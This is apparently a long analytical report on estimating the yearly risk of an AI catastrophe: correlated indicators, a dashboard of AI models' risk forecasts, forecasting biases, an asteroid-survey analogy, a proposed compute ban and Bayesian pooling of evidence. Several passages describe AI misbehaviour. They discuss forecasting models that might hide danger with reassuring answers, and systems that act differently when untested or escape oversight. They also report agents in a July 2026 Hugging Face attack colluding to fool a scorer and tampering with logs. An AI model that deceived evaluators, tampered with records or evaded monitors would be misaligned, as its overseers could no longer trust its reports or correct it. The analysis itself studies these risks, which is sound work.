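Five good readings multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, if the indicators are independent. But suppose all five come from the companies' own reports, and there is some chance w that a shared reporting practice sets all five at once. When it does, the five readings are worth no more than one. If each reading alone still appears in 80% of secure worlds and 40% of dangerous ones, five good readings multiply the odds by

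$$\frac{0.8\,w + 0.8^5\,(1-w)}{0.4\,w + 0.4^5\,(1-w)}$$

| Chance that a common cause sets all five readings | Odds of a secure world multiply by | Probability of a secure world, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 | 89% |
| 10% | 7.6 | 66% |
| 50% | 2.7 | 41% |
| 90% | 2.1 | 34% |
| 100% | 2 | 33% |

Even a 10% chance that the indicators share a common cause removes most of the benefit of having five of them. If that chance is 50%, a sixth good reading would slightly lower the multiplier, to 2.6, because perfect agreement among six indicators is evidence that they share a cause. Adding one indicator from a separate source, such as inspectors' findings, therefore helps more than adding several more company reports.

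The figures of 80% and 40% have to come from judgement, because there is no sample of secure and dangerous worlds from which to calculate them. The result depends heavily on these estimates. If the good reading appears in 70% of dangerous worlds instead of 40%, five independent good readings multiply the odds of a secure world by about 2 instead of 32. The adviser should write the estimates down before seeing the readings.

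### AIRO, a dashboard of machine forecasts

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard that displays estimates of the risk itself. Four leading AI models forecast the chance of various disasters, and the dashboard shows the unweighted median of their forecasts. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models repeat their forecasts every week. Each searches the web and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources.

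AIRO uses the four eligible models, at most one per family, that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. The first four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic. The yearly rates below come from their 10 September forecasts for an AI-caused catastrophe, converted with the same formula as the expert panels' forecasts.

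| Period | Chance of a catastrophe by the end of it | Average yearly rate during it |
|---|---|---|
| The next 12 months | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| The rest of the time to the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.14% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 6% | 0.29% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 12.3% | 0.14% |

The figure for the next 12 months is a tenth of the government's limit of 0.1% a year. In the same models' forecasts, the rate is about 29 times higher on average between 2031 and 2050, so the 12-month figure is not proof of safety. The forecast rate halves after 2050, which suggests that a period of acute risk eases, though the rate stays above the limit. LEAP's experts gave only a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050.

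The models also forecast a 0.04% chance of a catastrophe from any cause in the next 12 months and an 8.5% chance by 2050. As far as we can compare medians, AI accounts for about a quarter of that risk in the coming year and about 70% of it up to 2050.

The median hides a large disagreement between the models. For 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. These average 0.06% and 0.32% a year, so Opus 5's forecast meets the government's limit and GPT-6 Astra's is about three times the limit. The median of the four forecasts, which is the average of the middle two, was 6%, so the other two models must both have given at least 4.5%, which makes Opus 5 the outlier.

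The line-up will change as developers release better models, and this can move the reading even if the risk stays the same. If a new model that agreed with Opus 5 replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median for 2050 would fall from 6% to between 3% and 3.75%. To see how much of a change comes from the new line-up, the institute could run the old and new line-ups side by side for a few weeks. Readers can also follow the forecasts it publishes for each model.

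In a Financial Times column on 23 September, the economist Tim Harford gave AIRO's forecast for 2050 as less than 5%. If that was a new weekly reading, the average yearly rate for 2031 to 2050 fell from 0.29% to about 0.23% or less in two weeks. It is hard to think of an event that would justify such a change, so most of it was probably noise. The institute could measure this noise by running each model many times on the same day, and treat a weekly change as meaningful only if it was larger than the differences between those runs.

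AIRO also includes forecasts of smaller harms, which Harford considers an advantage because people can observe these harms and may learn something from them about the larger risks. A harm can be measured in deaths, illness or economic damage, with $220 billion in damage treated as equivalent to 100,000 deaths. If the models' forecasts of these harms are badly wrong, that will be a reason to distrust their forecasts of catastrophe. Accurate forecasts would be a weaker reason to trust them, because human forecasters' short-range accuracy did not show whose risk estimates to believe.

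### If AI progress is faster than expected

AIRO also links its forecasts to an indicator of danger. In September 2026, the models' median forecast for the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in March 2027 was 176. Each model then forecast the risk again, assuming a score that it gave only a 25% chance of being exceeded. The estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take the median from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

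By Bayes' rule, this factor is also a likelihood ratio, so the models' estimates imply that such a high score is 1.42 times as likely if a catastrophe will happen by 2030 as if one won't. The index is therefore a modest indicator, weaker than the one in the example above.

It is unclear how far to trust the figure of 1.42. Researchers can test such forecasts by saving a computer game, changing one thing and playing on from both versions. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tested eleven language models this way on 475 simulated worlds. Most predicted the direction of a change's effect better than chance, but estimated its size poorly. If AIRO's models are similar, they are probably right that faster progress raises the risk, but the factor could be quite different from 1.42.

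The institute's white paper on AIRO also includes preliminary forecasts under different policies. These are harder to interpret because a conditional forecast does not isolate a policy's effect. A government is more likely to impose emergency controls on AI when the danger is already high, so a perfect forecaster might give a higher chance of catastrophe in worlds with controls, even if the controls always reduce the risk. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an Astral Codex Ten essay based partly on conversations with staff at the institute, says that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts interviewed expected gradual improvement.

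### How well language models forecast extreme outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test of real-world questions. The leading systems came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, and some combined several models with specialised software, so the result doesn't directly cover the four models in AIRO. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolated from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a human record that hasn't been updated. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and plans a new round with superforecasters.

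Ordinary questions also can't test disaster forecasts well, because disasters are too rare to score. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) generates more disasters using Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations grow, fight and collapse. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts, for example, how much gold a civilisation will have up to 210 turns later. The researchers then continue the game and check the forecast. In one analysis the paper cites, about half of the treasuries at the two longest ranges ended below a level they should have had only a 10% chance of falling below.

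A more capable model does not always forecast better. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) asked 28 models for a range of possible outcomes in the same game. The correlation between their accuracy and their general capability was +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead but −0.42 for forecasts 210 turns ahead. The more capable models recognised growth and extrapolated it further, so the top of their range was much too high when the growth ended.

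To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public health measure stopped them. The more capable models again did worse. They did better when the growth was linear but the crash was the same. The pattern also appeared in forecasts of 1,339 measles seasons in American states between 1928 and 1962, where more capable models were more accurate two weeks ahead but less accurate twenty weeks ahead. In a forecast of Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but it still followed the trend and gave central estimates about seven million times too high.

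The more capable models did better, however, on yes-or-no questions about the game. This is somewhat reassuring for AIRO, because whether a catastrophe will happen is also a yes-or-no question. But the game questions were about fairly common events, while a 0.01% event would happen about once in 10,000 trials. AI progress may also be fast growth that eventually breaks down, in which case models that extrapolate it would overstate the later risk. The treasury forecasts suggest the opposite error, that models underestimate the chance of collapse. The tests are therefore a reason to distrust AIRO's long-range figures, but they don't show whether those figures are too high or too low. The newest model Merrill and colleagues tested, Opus 4.6, is older than all four models in AIRO.

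Another known bias is hedging. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found that language models pull their answers towards 50%, for instance giving 60% to something that deserves 85%. They corrected for this with a formula that pushes probabilities back towards 0 or 1. A simple version multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant a:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

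Here p is the model's answer and p′ is the corrected answer. If a is 1.5, a forecast of 60% becomes 65%, but AIRO's 6% for 2050 becomes 1.6% and its 0.47% for 2030 becomes 0.03%. A correction that barely changes ordinary forecasts can therefore cut a small risk by a factor of 14. Researchers can estimate a from thousands of settled questions about elections and prices, but nobody knows whether the same value applies to catastrophes.

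Human and machine forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports disagreement over whether this was one large correlated mistake or a sign that the usual forecasting methods don't work for AI. If the forecasting models still underestimate progress, their risk estimates may also be too low.

### Models as judges of their own danger

AIRO asks AI models to judge a risk that comes partly from models like them. Suppose honest models would give a reassuring forecast in 80% of secure worlds and 40% of dangerous ones, but in half of the dangerous worlds the models hide the danger by always giving a reassuring forecast. Reassuring forecasts then appear in 70% of dangerous worlds, so seeing one multiplies the odds of a secure world by only 0.8/0.7, or 1.14. Asking more models would hardly help if they would all hide the danger in the same worlds.

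There is no evidence that the four models are doing this, and their median for 2050 is three times that of LEAP's experts. The higher median is only mildly reassuring, because a deceptive model would probably avoid giving a suspiciously low answer.

Unintended influences could also distort the forecasts. Developers train their models in how to talk about AI risk, and a change in that training could raise or lower a forecast even if the danger stayed the same. The models can also find LEAP's results on the web, and perhaps AIRO's earlier ones. If their forecasts end up near a published number, their agreement is not independent confirmation. As a partial check, the institute could give the same evidence to human forecasters and to models from other developers, withhold earlier forecasts from them, and compare their answers.

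### The Doomsday Clock and the AI Safety Index

The Doomsday Clock is a much older signal that relies entirely on human judgement. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded by scientists from the project that built the atomic bomb, has published it since 1947. A board of experts decides how close humanity is to "midnight", or global catastrophe, and explains its reasons. In January 2026 the board set the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. The furthest was 17 minutes, in 1991.

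That is twelve times as long as 85 seconds, but the yearly risk hasn't necessarily risen twelvefold, because no formula connects the Clock's time to a probability. The board also considers nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats, so the Clock could move closer to midnight in a year when AI became safer. It can also miss short-lived dangers. The Clock stood at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended before the experts could react. To use the Clock as evidence, an adviser would have to estimate how often the board would choose 85 seconds in a secure world. That might be fairly often, since the Clock's purpose is to warn the public.

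The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade AI companies on matters such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, the best overall grade was a C+, and no company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe.

Such grades are useful for comparing companies and for shaming the worst into improving. They are less useful for estimating the hazard rate, because they measure what companies do about the danger rather than how much danger remains. If every company rose from a C to a B while its systems became ten times as dangerous, the world might well be less safe. A developer that the index doesn't cover could also cause a catastrophe. A low grade is probably more informative than a high one, since a company without a plan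 is unlikely to be safe, but a company with a plan may or may not be.

### How indicators stop working

An indicator can reach the top of its scale and stop showing further increases. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Systems with horizons of 20 and 200 hours might both appear as "at least 16 hours", so the dashboard would look steady while the horizon rose tenfold. Dashboard builders can recognise this problem when readings cluster near the maximum or are reported only as lower bounds.

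Indicators of protection can also reach their maximum while the protection is still imperfect. If monitoring catches all 20 of a developer's staged break-ins, it scores 100%, but by the rule of three it could still miss up to 15% of such attempts. Harder tests would help, provided the dashboard's builder runs the old and new tests together for a while so people can compare the scores.

Companies may also learn to do well on the indicator without becoming safer. Suppose a developer cuts its models' rate of dangerous answers from 10% to 1% on a public test, but only from 10% to 8% on a similar test that inspectors keep secret. The gap suggests the developer trained its models for the public test. A dashboard therefore needs some indicators that companies can't see in advance, and its builder has to replace them once they become known.

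AI systems can interfere with a dashboard's readings. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents worked together to fool an automatic scorer, and some tried to tamper with logs. A dashboard that relied on that scorer or those logs would have looked more reassuring the better the agents succeeded. One warning sign is a mismatch between logs the agents can access and records kept on separate equipment. Another is a system that behaves differently when it has reason to think nobody is testing it.

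Safety spending, safety staff numbers and completed tests are easy to count, but they measure effort rather than effect. If a company doubles its safety team and staged break-ins still succeed as often as before, the larger team has not yet improved the protection those break-ins test. A builder should therefore pair each measure of effort with a measure of effect, and give credit only when the measure of effect improves.

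An indicator can also remain accurate while the danger moves elsewhere. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not think seriously about what form it would take. Much of that computing power went into laptops and game consoles instead of mainframes. A dashboard that tracks the largest models at a few leading companies could miss the danger in the same way if smaller models that anyone can download become dangerous. Incidents involving systems the dashboard doesn't cover would be an early sign of this, but only if someone is looking for them.

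## Judging the rate from how the world is arranged

A country without nuclear reactors cannot have a reactor meltdown, and we can know this without observing the country for thousands of years. The absence of reactors is a structural proxy, a fact about how the world is arranged that lets us infer a low hazard rate. To use a structural proxy for AI, an assessor takes a path to catastrophe, identifies a condition it requires, and checks whether that condition has been removed.

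If a path carries a risk of 0.5% a year and the assessor becomes 99% sure that one of its necessary conditions has gone, the estimate for that path drops at once to 0.005% a year. By the rule of three, it would take 60,000 years without a catastrophe to support a bound that low. As with any risk model, the remaining 1% of doubt is about whether the argument is sound. The argument also does not cover paths that nobody has thought of.

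### How astronomers lowered the estimated risk of an impact

The best precedent is the search for asteroids. An asteroid wider than a kilometre would have global consequences if it hit the Earth, and in the 1990s the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of those that come near the Earth. According to Space.com's *About 17,000 Big Near-Earth Asteroids Remain Undetected*, NASA reached that goal in 2010. Its planetary defence officer, Lindley Johnson, said that 887 were known and perhaps 50 were left to find. None of the known ones threatens the Earth for the foreseeable future.

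*The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations* (2016) gives the average near-Earth asteroid a 4 in a billion chance of hitting the Earth each year. At that rate, the yearly risk from large asteroids with unknown orbits is roughly 1 in 270,000 when there are 937 of them and 1 in 5 million when there are only 50. The estimate fell by a factor of about 19 without a single impact. *Surveys, Astrometric Follow-up & Population Statistics* (2015) concludes that the searches have "mostly retired the risk" of an unanticipated impact by a globally devastating asteroid.

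Astronomers lowered the estimated risk of a large asteroid impact by finding that the large asteroids were already going to miss, without moving any of them. If one had been on course for the Earth, the search would have raised the estimate almost to certainty, but it might also have given people decades to respond.

The search for smaller asteroids is unfinished. Those wider than 140 metres can devastate a region, and NASA estimates that there are about 25,000 of them. Grav (2023), in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, put the catalogue at 38% complete and expected a new space telescope to bring it to about 76% after five years. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) estimates the yearly chance that an object of this size hits the Earth at 9.1 in 100,000. This figure is rough, because it comes from three impacts among five million simulated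 objects. Existing discoveries arguably reduce it by 38% to 55%, which leaves between 4 and 6 in 100,000.

### Why a search for dangerous AI would be harder

The asteroid survey worked partly because there are only about a thousand large objects to find, and the list stays accurate. New ones take hundreds of thousands to millions of years to arrive from more distant parts of the solar system, according to the National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010). A catalogue of dangerous AI models would be out of date within weeks, because developers release new models several times a year and anyone can copy a downloadable one. The chips used to train models are easier to count, because they are expensive physical objects and few factories can make the best ones.

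Astronomers also know the laws that govern what they find, so after measuring an asteroid's orbit they can calculate whether it will hit the Earth. Nobody can do a similar calculation for an AI model, so an inspector with a complete list of the world's models would still not know which of them could cause a catastrophe.

Finally, astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they have missed. If a new telescope detects 100 asteroids and 93 are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is about 93% complete, provided the asteroids that earlier surveys missed are not also harder for the new telescope to detect. They can also use the number of new discoveries. NEOWISE, an infrared survey from space, discovered one potentially hazardous asteroid wider than a kilometre. Based on that discovery and the share of such asteroids the survey was likely to detect, *Characterizing Subpopulations within the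 Near Earth Objects with NEOWISE* (2012) estimated that seven remained undiscovered, give or take seven. That made the catalogue of these asteroids about 96% complete, with a range from 89% to 99%.

Inspectors could compare two searches for data centres in the same way, perhaps one from sales records and one from satellite images. But unlike asteroids, data centres can be deliberately hidden. Suppose a country has 1,000 data centres and has hidden 100 of them from both searches. If each search independently finds 90% of the other 900, then 90% of the sites in the second search will also be in the first. Inspectors will conclude that the first search found 90% of the country's data centres, when it found only 81%.

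It is harder still to tell whether a list of paths to catastrophe is complete. The 2025 impact study argues that undiscovered asteroids are "known unknowns", whose orbits are probably like those of the asteroids already found. Nobody can say that undiscovered ways for AI to cause a disaster are probably like the known ones. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) makes its list logically complete by sorting the ways AI could kill everyone by who intended the killing: states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself or nobody. These five classes cover every case, but each contains countless specific routes, and humanity has to prevent all five. If each class carried a risk of 0.1% a year, preventing one would still leave a yearly risk of 0.4%.

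### Four ways to survive powerful AI

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead start from the ways humanity could survive. They consider the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each "survival story", one of these two premises is false. AI may never become that powerful, because the science is too hard or because humanity bans the research. Or it may become that powerful but not destroy humanity, because its goals give it no reason to or because people reliably detect and disable any system that would.

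| Condition | What people could observe | What could end it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability stops growing | Flat results on hard tests while spending on AI rises | A new training method | Months |
| Governments prevent dangerous development | Where AI chips are and what they are doing | A secret project, a withdrawal or cheaper training | Days to years |
| AI systems are aligned | Behaviour when a system has no reason to suspect a test | A new or retrained model | One release |
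| Oversight holds | Share of staged escapes that people catch and stop | A system that can evade the monitoring | Hours or days |

Any one of these conditions would defeat the argument. If each has a 60% chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. Cappelen and colleagues are considering survival over a few thousand years, so a condition that holds for ten years and then lapses would not count.

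A true scientific barrier would be the most durable of the four, since nobody would have to maintain it. But it would be hard to tell from a temporary slowdown, and flat test results may only mean that AI systems have reached the maximum score. Cappelen and colleagues think that obstacles such as a shortage of human-written training data may matter for decades rather than millennia. The barrier would also have to come early enough, because millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities, in control of weapons and much of the economy, might threaten humanity even if none were superintelligent.

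A ban needs continuing support and a clear boundary, and the narrowest bans are the hardest to define. Governments could ban only systems more capable than today's, all machine learning, or, at the extreme, programming languages. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on the danger, give up the profits and trust their rivals to stop. They suggest that an accident could bring governments together, although small accidents rarely persuade anyone and very large ones are less likely. People would also have to accept that AI caused the accident and that no simple fix would have prevented it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face clearly meets the first condition, but developers can respond to it by building better test environments. None of the past bans and restrictions that Cappelen and colleagues cite has shaped a technology for a thousand years.

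Humanity could survive through alignment even if an AI system doesn't share our values, as long as it has no reason to destroy us, for instance because it cares only about mathematics. But a system that ignored people would be of little use to its developer, who would then build another. Developers want AI workers that help one company compete with another, which gives those systems goals that conflict with some people's interests. Even if every system were aligned with its user, some users could be terrorists.

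The main problem with oversight is how reliable it must be. Suppose AI systems make 10,000 attempts a year to escape human control, and any success would cause a catastrophe. A 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years requires a yearly rate of about 0.01%, so at most one attempt in 100 million could succeed. By the rule of three, inspectors would need to stage 300 million attempts without a single success to support that claim. Cappelen and colleagues add that safety will not always improve as fast as danger grows, and that researchers will be tempted to build more powerful systems as long as oversight works.

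Of the four conditions, governments could check a ban in the way most like an asteroid survey, because AI chips can be counted.

### What inspectors would see under a ban

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, describe in detail how such a ban could work. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, required. Inspectors would have to approve training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.

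To enforce these limits, governments would register every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move them to monitored sites where necessary. They would find the largest groups first.

| Number of H100s or equivalent | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | Deadline for registering groups this large |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
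| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the very largest groups of chips, the deadline comes at about the time the chips could complete a forbidden run. Satellites and electricity records can reveal sites with 10,000 chips or more. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Inspectors would therefore also rely on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers. At registered sites, they could use cameras, power readings and reruns of declared work to check that the chips were not training a forbidden model.

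Chips already on the black market are an obvious gap in the coalition's monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A secret project with 1,000 of these chips, 1% of the low estimate, could reach the limit in 12 days. Coalition members could demand inspections of suspicious sites, but no more than 20 a year in any country. If one secret site were hidden among 1,000 equally suspicious ones, 20 inspections would have a 2% chance of finding it. The coalition's confidence would depend mostly on intelligence that could narrow down the suspicious sites.

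Better training methods would also weaken the limits. In recent years, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for four years, 16 chips could train a model in nine days that would take them two years now. Progress can also be abrupt. By one estimate, the transformer, which underlies today's language models, alone reduced the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods. Compliance would be much harder to verify than the location of a data centre, since a few people with ordinary computers could work on an entirely different approach to AI.

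The draft's largest gap may be the models that already exist. It would allow people to keep using them, because the models available in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Developers have released more capable models since then, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could do serious harm without any further training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can cause a catastrophe through use alone, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. They say it is much harder to check what a model is used for than whether someone is training a new one.

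If the coalition found no violations, the adviser could conclude that large, open training projects had probably stopped, but would still need other evidence about small secret projects and the use of existing models.

### Restraint and removal

A low hazard rate may depend on people continuing to hold back. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The company kept its chips, staff and methods, so it could start again whenever it chose. Other developers can also catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would reach the American level in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably reach that level in a couple of years.

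To estimate the rate under restraint, an assessor has to include the chance that it ends. Let ℓ be the yearly chance that the restraint lapses, D the average number of years until governments restore it, and h the hazard rate during a lapse. When all the risks are small, lapses contribute about

$$\bar h \approx \ell \times D \times h$$

to the average yearly risk. If a ban has a 2% chance of lapsing each year, a lapse lasts five years on average, and the hazard during a lapse is 3% a year, the contribution is 0.3%. That is three times the government's limit, even if the risk is zero while the ban holds.

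Removing the means of causing a catastrophe makes a lapse less dangerous. Scher and colleagues think that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the means to create superintelligence. If the danger took ten years to return after a lapse began, and lapses were equally likely to end at any time, about 14% of them would last long enough to become dangerous. The contribution would then fall from 0.3% to 0.04% a year, which is within the limit.

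Scher and colleagues kept the chips so that people could go on using them safely for purposes such as medicine and science. Under their draft, a country must give a year's notice before withdrawing and must hand over or disable its chips before it leaves. They admit this may be hard to enforce, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Governments could make a sudden exit harder by fitting chips with switches that let other countries turn them off, or by placing important data centres in third countries.

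The adviser should say how soon the danger would return if people stopped maintaining the current arrangement. For catalogued asteroids, this would take a very long time, because they would stay on their predicted paths even if every telescope closed. If a company ended its pause, the danger could return the same afternoon.

### Whether to expect a lasting fall

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason to want structural change. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which governments can't reliably stop individuals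 or small groups from doing serious harm, no institution can make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives.

Suppose a future AI system let any of a million people cause a catastrophe. To keep the total risk below 0.1% a year, each person could have at most a one in a billion chance of causing one that year. Appeals to conscience could hardly achieve that. Governments would have to reduce the number of people with the capability or become extremely good at catching those who meant to use it. Either could require intrusive surveillance and a dangerous concentration of power. Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarian governments could misuse parts of the agreement they propose, though they think an unrestrained race to superintelligence is a greater threat to freedom.

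Thorstad, whose model of the time of perils appears earlier, doubts that the risk will fall far enough for long enough. People who think the risk is high now usually blame powerful new technology. But future technology will be more powerful still, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise. If they expect the risk to fall and stay low, they need to explain why humanity will soon get much better at managing technology.

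One explanation is that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting more as a single community. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population. Uniting the world would therefore give their governments at most 20 times as many people to care about, and at most 20 times as much reason to reduce the risk. Thorstad considers this far too little, since the argument at issue depends on the risk falling by several orders of magnitude. Keeping the risk below 0.1% a year may require a much smaller drop, but nobody knows how far the risk would fall if governments cared 20 times as much.

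Thorstad thinks the best argument for a lasting fall in risk is the economic one, that richer societies will spend more on safety. He objects that Aschenbrenner's original model treats consumption as the source of danger, when most of the feared risk comes from technology. The later version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner partly answers this by linking the hazard to technology directly. But the world will still probably spend too little on global safety, because each country would prefer others to pay for it. Safety technology can also be dangerous. A machine that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, so Ord thinks research into such machines would be a bad idea.

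Settling other planets, which some people hope will make humanity safe, offers little protection over the next few decades, when a government would have to decide whether to lift its controls. Settlements would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the natural existential risk this century at 1 in 10,000 and the total at 1 in 6, so removing all the natural risk would barely change the total. Cappelen and colleagues imagine people escaping to a planet where AI systems could not work or that they would not try to reach. That might save a small part of humanity, but a hostile AI could probably travel between planets at least as easily as people can.

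Another reply is that technology may reach a ceiling, leaving no more dangerous inventions to make. That would end the transition risk, but the state risk would remain because people would have to live indefinitely with everything they had invented, including any black balls. The state risk could be high if attack turned out to be easier than defence.

AI itself might end the time of perils, for instance if a single, reliable AI-run authority lowered the risk from every other danger, including engineered pandemics, wars and rogue AI. Thorstad mentions this possibility but sets it aside as too complicated for the paper, which leaves the main gap in the critique. But an adviser cannot use this possibility to show that AI is safe, because handing power to such a system would be safe only if alignment or oversight had already succeeded.

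## Combining the evidence and deciding whether the dangerous period is over

The adviser now has several kinds of evidence about the yearly risk of catastrophe, and the government wants one answer on whether that risk is tolerable. The adviser has to combine the evidence into a single estimate, compare it with a limit, and say what should happen if the answer turns out to be wrong.

### One calculation with two hypotheses

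Suppose that only two worlds are possible. In the secure world, the hazard rate s is 1 in 100,000 a year. In the dangerous world, the rate d is 1% a year. If q is the probability that the world is dangerous, the expected rate is

$$\bar h = q\,d + (1-q)\,s$$

An adviser who starts with even odds has an expected rate of about 0.5% a year.

The government has so far tolerated a catastrophe risk of 0.1% a year. But a declaration that the danger is over might stand for decades, so suppose the government will make one only if the expected rate is at most 0.01% a year.

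T years without a catastrophe multiply the odds that the world is secure by e^((d−s)T), where d and s are the yearly rates of catastrophe in a dangerous and a secure world. Ten such years multiply the odds by only 1.1, which raises the probability of a secure world from 50% to 52.5%. A hundred such years raise it to 73%, but the expected yearly rate of catastrophe is still 0.27%, 27 times the limit.

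To meet a limit L, the odds that the world is secure must reach

$$\frac{1-q}{q} = \frac{d-L}{L-s}$$

With these figures, the odds against the world being dangerous must reach 110 to 1, so the probability that it is dangerous has to fall to about 0.9%. An adviser who starts at even odds therefore needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 110. Getting that much evidence from quiet years alone would take about 470 years, and meeting even the looser yearly risk limit of 0.1% would take about 220.

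The answer depends heavily on the starting odds and on the yearly risk in the dangerous world. Each cell shows the likelihood ratio needed to reach an expected rate of 0.01%, followed in brackets by the number of quiet years that would produce that ratio.

| Starting chance of a secure world | Dangerous rate of 0.1% | Dangerous rate of 1% | Dangerous rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 (4,500 years) | 990 (690 years) | 9,990 (92 years) |
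| 50% | 10 (2,300 years) | 110 (470 years) | 1,110 (70 years) |
| 90% | 1.1 (110 years) | 12 (250 years) | 123 (48 years) |

A higher dangerous rate requires stronger evidence that the world is secure, but that evidence also builds up faster with each quiet year, because at a higher rate a catastrophe would probably have happened already. At a dangerous rate of 1% a year, someone who starts 10% confident that the world is secure needs evidence 81 times as strong as someone who starts 90% confident.

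An adviser should try a range of dangerous rates and report the worst result, because assuming a very high dangerous rate can make the expected rate too low. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assumption that is cautious for one question may be too optimistic for another. Starting from even odds, ten quiet years leave an expected rate of 0.48% if the dangerous rate is 1%, 2.8% if it is 13%, and 0.34% if it is 50%. The 13% case gives the highest result because that rate is large but could still easily produce no catastrophe in ten years.

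### Why the chance of being wrong matters most

When the expected rate is exactly 0.01%, nine-tenths of it comes from the 0.9% chance that the world is dangerous. Ord and colleagues describe this effect for flawed arguments. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the secure world's hazard rate were that low, the required likelihood ratio would fall only from 110 to 99.

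By contrast, halving the chance that the world is dangerous would cut the expected rate by 45%. The adviser should therefore spend most of the remaining effort looking for ways the verdict of "secure" could be wrong.

### Pooling evidence that shares an assumption

Suppose the adviser collects five pieces of evidence and estimates a likelihood ratio for each. These figures are invented.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
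|---|---|
| Ten years without a catastrophe | 1.1 |
| A thorough search for precursors finds none | 4 |
| Safeguards stop every staged attack | 5 |
| Forecasters give a low estimate | 2 |
| Inspectors find no secret data centres | 3 |

The adviser can multiply the likelihood ratios only if each one measures what its evidence adds to the evidence already counted. If they all do, the product is 132, which would bring the expected rate down to 0.0085% and justify a declaration. But if the forecasters based their estimate on the search and the staged attacks, and added no judgement of their own, their likelihood ratio should be 1. The product would then be 66, which is too low to justify a declaration.

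Shared assumptions are harder to deal with. The search, the staged attacks and the forecasts all assume that AI systems do not hide what they would do when nobody is watching. Suppose that in a fraction f of dangerous worlds the systems hide it so well that all three results look just as they would in a secure world. If the three have a combined likelihood ratio of L when the assumption holds, their real combined value is

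$$\frac{1}{f + (1-f)/L}$$

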